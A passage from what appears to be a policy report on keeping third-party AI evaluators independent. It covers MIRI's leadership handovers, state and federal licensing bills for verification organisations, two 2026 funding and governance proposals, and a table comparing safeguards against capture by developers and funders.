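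Founders make succession harder at small evaluators. A developer may share an unreleased model because it trusts a particular person, and a successor may have to earn that trust again. Written access agreements between the developer and the evaluator, and a deputy who already deals with the developers, would reduce the risk of losing access.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, shows that a founder can stay without running everything. In 2015 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, left for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Nate Soares, already a researcher at MIRI, took over the next month. In 2023 Soares became president, Yudkowsky became chair of the board, and Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, became chief executive. Each new leader knew the staff and donors, and there was no long gap between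 leaders.

Money probably helped too. In 2021 a donor gave MIRI about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency and limited how much it could spend each year until 2025, so no other funder could easily have used a change of leader to extract concessions. MIRI chose insiders each time, which made the handovers smooth but gave outsiders little chance to question its direction. MIRI also does research rather than testing developers' models, so its new leaders had no access agreements to renegotiate.

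### Verification organisations and their licences

Legislators hope that licences will make private evaluators more trustworthy. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets an organisation earn an official designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods", according to Kalkar and colleagues. They compare it with several other measures:

| Measure | Who decides which organisations qualify | Whether developers must use one |
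|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | The state's Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted) | The Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot with up to five organisations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Not specified, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | The state's attorney general | No |
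| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed, federal) | The US Department of Commerce | Yes, very large frontier developers twice a year |

In California, a designated organisation still has to attract clients. If developers can choose among several, they have a reason to pick the most lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could take a risky package of mortgages to another agency if the first refused it the top grade. A verification organisation whose head annoys developers could keep its designation but lose its clients.

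The power to revoke licences helps regulators deal with evaluators who have become too close to developers. Ohio's bill would allow revocation if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. But officials can also threaten to revoke the licence of an organisation they find too critical, and might hint that they would drop the threat if it replaced its head. The Government Operations Agency's secretary is a governor's appointee, so a governor's friends in the industry could lobby for this. Under the federal bill, the department issuing licences would be the one that chose a director for its own testing centre and dropped him within four days. Any licensing law should require written reasons for a revocation and allow an appeal to a court before it takes effect.

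### Two designs from late 2026

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small body to judge whether developers have given adequate answers about who controls their AI systems. The paper judges independence by who can remove a member and who pays them. The body would have five to seven members on fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Developers and large investors would pay a levy into a pool, with no contributor providing more than 20%. They would commit two years of funding before the body published its first judgement. No developer or fund being judged could have a seat.

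A 20% cap requires at least five contributors. With five, each provides 20%, and if one leaves, the others each provide 25% and break the cap. Six equal contributors could lose one and stay within it. The cap also doesn't stop two developers from threatening to leave together. The two years of advance funding may be more useful, since salaries wouldn't be at immediate risk if a contributor stopped paying.

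The proposal doesn't specify who appoints the members. If they choose their own successors, the body could become as closed to outside correction as Anthropic's trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want supervisors inside each developer, paid from a pool and able to stop dangerous training runs or releases. This would begin with a contract, and they admit that a developer facing a costly stop could simply withdraw. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, as they disclose.)

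Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers pay for evaluations. A fund administrator would collect the fees, choose a qualified evaluator for each job and pay for completed stages of work, whatever the result. A separate part of the system would decide who qualified as an evaluator. Developers could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose a friendlier one. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. If information was still missing, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding it.

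This would greatly reduce developers' leverage over any one evaluator. It would also make the fund administrator the most attractive target for capture, because the administrator would choose who got the work. Kalkar and colleagues recommend an independently selected committee with fixed terms to oversee these choices, but don't say who should select it. Their model for the funding is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors and gets its money from compulsory fees. Those fees protect the board's income, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and can remove them. The commission dismissed the chair in 2021, and the next chair resigned in 2025, reportedly at the request of the commission's new head.

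### Comparing the safeguards

Each safeguard deals with one kind of dependence:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders, with a cap on each | One funder threatening the whole budget | Funders can act together |
| An endowment | Threats to withhold next year's grant | The donor may choose the first trustees |
| Compulsory pooled fees | Developers refusing to pay a critical evaluator | Lobbying whoever sets the fees |
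| Assignment by a third party | Developers shopping for a lenient evaluator | Influencing the person who assigns the work |
| Guaranteed access to models | Developers shutting out an evaluator | Giving access late or incompletely |
| A right to publish | Developers or funders suppressing findings | Claiming that the results are trade secrets |

An endowment gives the most complete protection against pressure from funders, but few institutions can afford one. An institute that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs £250 million to support a £10 million budget. Meta tried a cheaper version for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. It put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. The board still relies on Meta for top-ups.

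Publication rights also need exceptions for security. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full findings to the developer and the body that oversees evaluators, and publishing a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. A fixed publication date would stop a developer from delaying the statement by disputing it.

The test proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues identifies problems that a list of formal appointment powers would miss. The Turing Institute's trustees could choose its chief executive, but the government provided much of the money. At the Future of Humanity Institute, which had generous donors, the university controlled the contracts. An evaluator could pass both parts of the test and still depend on developers for every model it examined, so the test should also cover who can cut off access to the models. A developer that pays its share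 into a pool and has no say over appointments can still make an evaluator's head look like a failure by withholding its models.
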